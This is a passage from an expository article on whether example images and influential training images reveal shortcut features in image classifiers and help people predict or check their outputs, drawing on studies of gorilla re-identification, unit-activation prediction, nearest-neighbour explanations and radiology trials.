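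A better control would be a network that sees the patch but has no reason to use it, for example because the patch appears equally often in every class. Heat maps can fail such a control. In Adebayo and colleagues' tests on tagged hand X-rays, the maps' similarity to an ideal map showing only the tag was 0.65 to 0.81 for networks that relied on the tag, and still 0.46 to 0.61 for normal networks, which ignored it.

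### Gorillas and their infants

A planted square is much more conspicuous than most real shortcuts. In *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (September 2026), Nolting, Schild and colleagues looked for features that nobody had planted. They examined a network that recognises individual gorillas in camera-trap photographs. It encodes each photograph so that photographs of the same gorilla end up close together, rather than choosing from a fixed list of classes. Its developers started with DINOv3, a network already trained on other images, and trained it further on labelled photographs of gorillas.

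The researchers first tested whether the network encodes a gorilla's sex, even though it was trained without sex labels. They fitted a linear probe that predicts sex from the network's internal numbers. On gorillas left out of both the probe's training and the network's further training, the probe gave a random male photograph a higher "male" score than a random female one 91% of the time. The network also uses this information. When the researchers shifted its internal numbers towards the opposite sex, the closest match among other gorillas changed to that sex for 24% of the photographs, compared with less than 4% for shifts in random directions.

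They then traced the probe to its training photographs with a version of representer points, much as Konz and colleagues had traced "snake" with TRAK. Blackbacks, males that have not fully matured, were four times as common among the photographs that contributed most as in the whole training set. Even people can find them hard to tell from adult females. Mature silverbacks and most adult females lie far from the probe's boundary and have little effect on where it runs. So the tracing shows which gorillas are hard to classify, but not which visible features the probe uses to tell males from females.

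No single gorilla was essential to the probe's score. Removing all photographs of one gorilla and refitting the probe changed the score by at most 0.016, and sometimes improved it.

The photographs of gorillas can't be the main origin of these concepts, although the paper's subtitle refers to their "origins". Sex was about as easy to read from the original DINOv3 as from the network after further training. The influential photographs therefore explain how the probe draws its boundary. The study did not trace DINOv3's own training images, so it doesn't show where the network first learned to encode sex.

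Heat maps revealed a feature that could be a shortcut. In most photographs, they highlighted the face and parts of the body that differ between the sexes, but in photographs of a female nursing an infant, they often highlighted the infant as well. An infant is good evidence that the adult is female, but it isn't part of her body, and a network that relied on it might do worse once the infant had grown up.

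Nolting and colleagues call this a potential shortcut but did not test it by editing photographs. One could test it by comparing photographs of the same female with and without her infant, or by adding an infant to a photograph of a male. They also warn that their heat maps of test images were often very similar for different influential photographs, because the network encodes all the gorillas in much the same way. Ten maps that highlight the infant may therefore provide little more evidence than one.

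### When every image has the feature

In all these studies, a person or another network still has to name the feature. The map of the sheep shows where the red square is, but the network could be using the colour red, the square shape, the sharp edges or anything unusual in that corner. Changing one of these at a time would show which it uses. A blurred background is harder to identify because there is no compact object to notice. In Adebayo and colleagues' tests on images of hands, the heat maps for blur had a similarity of only 0.13 to 0.21 to the ideal map, even when the network relied on the blur.

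A feature is also harder to notice the more common it is. Suppose all ten images in a list of influential cows show grass. Whether this is surprising depends on how many of the training cows stand on grass, since ten cows chosen at random might all do so too:

| Share of training cows on grass | Chance that ten random cows all stand on grass |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
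| 100% | 100% |

If 50% of the class's images contain grass, finding it in ten out of ten influential images strongly suggests that grass affects the ranking. At 95%, the same result means very little, and at 100%, any random selection would also show grass in every image. Yet a classifier is most likely to rely on a shortcut at these high percentages, as Bacha and George found when they raised the share of dogs with a patch. Lists of influential images are therefore least informative about the shortcuts that appear in the largest share of a class's images.

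Printing random images from the same class next to each list would at least show which features the list overrepresents. If every image in a class shares a feature, the comparison has to be with other classes. A person who sees tagged hands from one class next to untagged hands from the others may well notice the tag, but random images from each class would show it just as clearly, without influence scores.

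Sometimes a dataset's records reveal the problem sooner than the images do. Nolting and colleagues also fitted a probe to predict sex from a network's representations of 13 polar bears from several zoos. A table of the bears by zoo and sex would show that two of the zoos had only females, so the enclosure background could give away the sex. To rule this out, the researchers tested the probe on a zoo left out of its training data. The probe made no ranking errors, but the test included only two bears.

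Comparing classes also turns up too many differences. If every cow in the training set stands on grass and no dog does, you can't tell from those images whether the classifier relies on grass or on shape, size or colour. Telling them apart takes images from elsewhere, such as Neuhaus and colleagues' images of bird feeders without hummingbirds.

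## Do example images help people predict or check a classifier?

User studies of example images measure whether people can predict a classifier's output, whether they notice when it is wrong, and whether they feel they understand it. These three outcomes are easy to confuse. For example, the cow-and-dog classifier gives the label "dog" to the cow on a bare beach, partly behind a boat. Someone who expects that label has predicted the classifier correctly. Rejecting the label after seeing it counts as catching an error, but only requires knowing what a cow looks like. People who find the example images clear may be unable to do either.

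Prediction also needs a fair test. If a classifier is right about 90% of its images, a person who always expects the right answer will predict it 90% of the time without any explanation. Researchers can get around this by using many images that the classifier gets wrong, or by asking about a part of the network that has no right answer people could know in advance. (The pilot study of MMD-critic did neither, because its participants were learning ImageNet's own categories.)

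### Predicting how a unit responds

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether people could predict which images activate single units in GoogLeNet, an older image classifier. Here, a unit is one channel of a layer. It applies the same calculation at every position in the image, and its activation is how strongly it responds. Participants saw reference images with very high and very low activations, then picked which of two new photographs activated the unit strongly. Guessing would be right half the time.

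| Reference images | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Photographs from ImageNet | 92% |
| Synthetic images, generated to activate the unit | 82% |
| None | close to 50% |

The researchers had included the photographs only as a baseline for the synthetic images. Participants were also more confident with photographs and answered correctly about 3.7 seconds faster. This experiment had ten participants, but a second one with 23 gave the same result and showed no significant difference between experts and lay people. Accuracy fell to 73% for photographs and 65% for synthetic images when participants saw only one reference image.

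Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the test with more than 1,900 online workers on 767 units from nine networks. With photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time for all nine networks. Larger networks and more training data made no practical difference, and the newer designs ConvNeXt and ViT did worse than GoogLeNet.

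Both studies made the questions as easy as possible by choosing new photographs with extreme activations. When Zimmermann and colleagues instead chose photographs from around the 99th percentile, accuracy dropped sharply when the reference images were photographs and almost to chance when they were synthetic. Photographs at that level still activate the unit strongly, since only about 1 in 100 images would activate it more. Units that people understood well on the easy questions were not reliably understood on the harder ones.

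The cow-and-dog classifier shows why extreme images are so forgiving. Suppose one viewer has concluded that it detects cow shape and another that it detects grass. Both then have to say which of two photographs has the higher difference between the cow and dog logits:

| Photographs | Logit differences | Viewer who thinks "shape" | Viewer who thinks "grass" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow in a meadow, dog on a bare beach | 4 and −3 | right | right |
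| Empty meadow, cow on a bare beach | 1 and 0 | wrong | right |
| Cow on a bare beach, dog on a bare beach | 0 and −3 | right | has to guess |

The first pair doesn't distinguish the two viewers, although each has understood only half of what the classifier does.

### From units to class scores

Images can be sorted by class score, as they can by a unit's activation, so the results for units probably carry over in part. They suggest that people who have seen the top images for a class can recognise other images that would rank near the top. But participants have to work out what a unit responds to from the reference images, whereas they can often predict class scores from the name of the class. Anyone can guess that a photograph of a cow will get a higher "cow" score than one of a flagpole, even without seeing examples. A test of whether examples help people predict class scores therefore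 has to use images for which the name is no help, such as two cows with very different scores.

The harder questions may also be the more relevant ones for classes. With a thousand equally common classes, each makes up 0.1% of the images, so a photograph at the 99th percentile of the "hummingbird" score probably doesn't show a hummingbird, but may show a bird feeder. Shortcut features would show up in this range, where people's predictions about units had already become much worse. A class score also combines many units, some raising it and some lowering it, so a person who understood several of them might still be unable to predict the total.

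### Bayesian teaching

*Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (Yang, Vong and colleagues, 2021) directly tested people's predictions of the class a classifier would choose. The study started from the premise that people expect a classifier to judge an image as they would, which the paper calls belief projection. Bayesian teaching is meant to correct this by choosing the examples most likely to lead a viewer to the classifier's actual answer.

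The method needs a model of the viewer. Suppose $x$ is the photograph to be classified, $E_1$ is a pair of training images from the class that the classifier chose, and $E_2$ is a pair from the other class on offer. The probability of selecting these four examples is

$$P(E_1, E_2) \propto \frac{L(x \mid E_1)}{L(x \mid E_1) + L(x \mid E_2)}$$

where $L(x \mid E)$ is how well $x$ fits a class known only from the two images in $E$. The fraction is the probability that the simulated viewer gives the same answer as the classifier.

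A simplified version places each photograph on a line from meadow (0) through beach (about 4) to indoors (about 8). The simulated viewer expects each class to centre on the average of its two examples, with a variance of 1.5. The photograph to be classified is the cow behind the boat, at position 4, which the classifier labels "dog":

| Dogs shown | Cows shown | Probability that the simulated viewer answers "dog" |
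|---|---|---|
| Two on a beach (4 and 5) | Two in a meadow (0 and 1) | **0.98** |
| Two on a beach (4 and 5) | Two on a beach (3 and 4) | 0.50 |
| Two indoors (7 and 8) | Two on a beach (3 and 4) | 0.02 |

The first set would be the most likely choice because it suggests that the background matters. But it suggests this only to a viewer who compares backgrounds. A person who compares shapes would see two dogs, two cows and a photograph of a third cow, and would still expect "cow". Yang and colleagues used the same network for the simulated viewer as for the classifier, so they assumed that people judge similarity much as the network does. This assumption is likely to fail when the classifier relies on a shortcut feature.

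In the experiment, 631 people guessed which of two ImageNet classes a "robot" would choose for each of 150 photographs. The classifier was wrong about 100 of them. One group saw no explanation, while another saw four helpful examples, plus heat maps on all the images:

| | No explanation (76 people) | Examples and heat maps (66 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct guesses when the classifier was right | 85.3% | 78.9% |
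| Correct guesses when the classifier was wrong | 32.5% | 44.0% |
| Correct guesses overall | 49.8% | 55.0% |

The overall gain depends on the unusually high share of errors. If the same percentages held for a classifier that was right 90% of the time, the explanations would lower the overall figure from 80.0% to 75.4%. They would raise it only if the classifier was wrong on more than about 36% of the photographs.

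The heat maps, rather than the examples, seem to have helped people predict the errors. When Yang and colleagues separated the effects, the heat maps made people better at predicting the classifier's wrong answers and worse at predicting its right ones. Showing examples rather than none had no significant effect on either, though this comparison included randomly chosen examples. People predicted better with helpful examples than with random ones when the classifier was right, especially for unfamiliar classes, but not clearly when it was wrong. That comparison included more than 60,000 guesses, so it would probably have detected a large effect.

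Even the benefit for right answers calls for some caution, because the examples can reveal the answer. The method uses the classifier's answer to select them, as with the beach dogs that reveal the answer for the cow behind the boat. People saw new examples with every photograph, and the experiment didn't test whether they could predict the classifier's answer for the next photograph without examples.

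### When similar images make a wrong label look right

To test whether people can catch a classifier's errors, researchers usually show them a photograph with the classifier's label and ask them to accept or reject the label. The explanation provided is often a row of nearest neighbours, the images most similar to the photograph in the network's representation. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) found that nearest neighbours helped people at least as much as heat maps did on ImageNet. On the harder task of telling dog breeds apart, heat maps made people and the classifier together less accurate than the classifier alone.

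Nearest neighbours have a drawback of their own, which Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *PCNN*, demonstrated with 200 bird species. If a classifier mistakes an elegant tern for a Caspian tern, it can still find Caspian terns in the training set that look very much like the photograph. A lay person compares them, sees a good match and accepts the label. The researchers therefore tried taking one neighbour from each of the five most probable classes, so that people could also see the alternatives. Both groups saw five examples per photograph, and half of the photographs in the pool were misclassified:

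| Examples shown | People | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five from the predicted class | 33 | **91.0%** | 22.3% | 54.6% |
| One from each of the five most probable classes | 27 | 79.8% | **49.3%** | **64.6%** |

With examples from the predicted class alone, people accepted nearly 78% of the wrong labels. An earlier study cited by Nguyen and colleagues found a rate of 81.5% on the same bird dataset. These rates alone don't show that the examples caused people to accept wrong labels, because lay people who can't tell terns apart might accept most labels anyway. But the comparison between the groups shows that the choice of examples makes a large difference.

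The contrasting examples also made people more likely to reject correct labels. In a set with equal numbers of correct and wrong labels, about 71% of the rejections in each group would be justified, although the group that saw examples from five classes rejected more than twice as many labels. Whether this is an improvement in practice depends on how common and how harmful the errors are. The classifier in the study was right on 88.6% of the test photographs. At that rate, people would make the correct decision 83% of the time with examples from one class and 76% with examples from five, while accepting every label would be correct 88.6% of the time. Contrasting examples would still be preferable if accepting a wrong label did much more harm than rejecting a correct one.

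Showing typical images of the predicted class may be another way to expose a mismatch. In *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, Ford and Keane (2025) asked 98 people to judge a classifier of handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script they were unlikely to know. One group saw three ordinary nearest neighbours, and the other saw three digits close to the average appearance of the predicted class, with extra weight on the regions that matter to the classifier. The advantage of these typical digits was that they were less similar to the digit being classified. On a five-point scale of correctness, wrong labels averaged 2.49 with the typical digits and 2.83 with the nearest neighbours, while right labels averaged 4.33 and 4.35. The typical digits therefore made people slightly more suspicious of wrong labels, with almost no change in how they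 rated right ones.

Another approach is to mark which parts of two images match. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022), in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, built classifiers that compare regions of a photograph with regions of training images before assigning a class. People rejected wrong labels more accurately when shown these matches than when shown the other explanations tested, including nearest neighbours. People and classifier together were more accurate than either alone, both on ImageNet and on bird images. However, the classifier must be specially designed, as a part-prototype network is.

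Most of this is evidence that examples can teach people about terns or Kannada digits, as a field guide does. A person can reject the label "Caspian tern" without knowing which feature caused the classifier's error, and may be no better at predicting its next mistake. The results also suggest that influential images could mislead people, although none of these studies tested them. Methods such as the gradient cosine tend to select training images that resemble the explained photograph and have the label used in the calculation. If that label is the classifier's own wrong prediction, the selected images may persuade people to accept it as effectively as a row of Caspian terns does.

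### Trials with doctors

Medical studies more directly suggest that examples can lead people to accept errors, because some include a condition without explanations. In *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (2024), six radiologists diagnosed lung nodules with help from a classifier. They saw its prediction alone, the prediction with scores for properties that radiologists also use, or the prediction and scores with example images for those properties. *Proto-Caps* reports that the explanations raised diagnostic accuracy when the classifier was right and tended to produce more wrong diagnoses when it was wrong. The sample was very small, and this summary doesn't separate the effect of the images from that of the scores.

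The same radiologists spoke well of the examples. One commented that they can draw attention back to parts of a finding that were overlooked at first. This may well be true, and it is consistent with the results, since an example can also draw attention to the parts that support a wrong diagnosis.

*Care to Explain* (Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger trial that compared example images with another type of explanation, using chest X-rays and advice from a simulated AI assistant. According to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists prefer local AI advice over global*, 220 physicians each read eight cases, and the global explanations consisted of similar images from earlier cases. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) reports that local explanations, which refer to features of the X-ray itself, led to higher accuracy and made physicians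 more receptive to the advice. The type of explanation affected physicians even when they were unaware of it. But because the assistant was simulated, the similar images couldn't reveal how a real classifier had reached its answer. For these images, the trial shows only how physicians react to seeing past cases.

More recent trials that use example images are rare and small. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) studied ten sonographers who estimated gestational age from ultrasound images with help from a prototype-based model. Its three-stage design includes a measure of appropriate reliance, which is useful because counting how often people follow a model doesn't distinguish following good advice from following bad advice.

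### Liking an explanation

People's opinions of an explanation are a poor guide to how well it helps them do a task. Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, surveyed 33 physicians about written, visual and combined explanations. The physicians rated a written report with a box around the finding highest, and 88% agreed that it is important for an AI system to explain a diagnosis. Yet half of the participants trusted false diagnoses across the explanations tested. Clinicians also sometimes say they are sceptical of a system's advice but follow it anyway.

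Users' preferences can also change with use. *Saliency-Enhanced Content-Based Image Retrieval for Diagnosis Support in Dermatology Consultation* mentions an earlier study of skin lesions in which users gradually came to prefer the classifier's class probabilities to similar images. A study that measures only first impressions would not detect such a change.

*I-CEE* (2023), a method that adapts example images to what a person already knows, illustrates a better practice. Participants wrote down the features they used to work out the classifier's predictions for birds and traffic signs, and separately rated their own understanding. The control group saw examples chosen by Bayesian teaching, another serious method, rather than no examples.

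Influential images have been tested this way much less. *Exploring Practitioner Perspectives On Training Data Attribution Explanations* (2023) reports interviews with machine-learning practitioners in high-risk fields, who generally liked the idea of learning about a model through its training data. Participants in the AIDE study rated their own understanding, and those in Adebayo and colleagues' shortcut study said whether they would recommend a classifier. None of these studies measured whether influential images help people predict outputs, and no trial published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have done so for an image classifier.

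Such a trial wouldn't need to be very large. It could use a classifier with a known shortcut and show one group influential images, another group random images of the same class, and a third group no images. Everyone would predict the classifier's output for new photographs in which the object and the shortcut occur separately. If people's scores had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, about 63 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a real 10-point difference between two groups.
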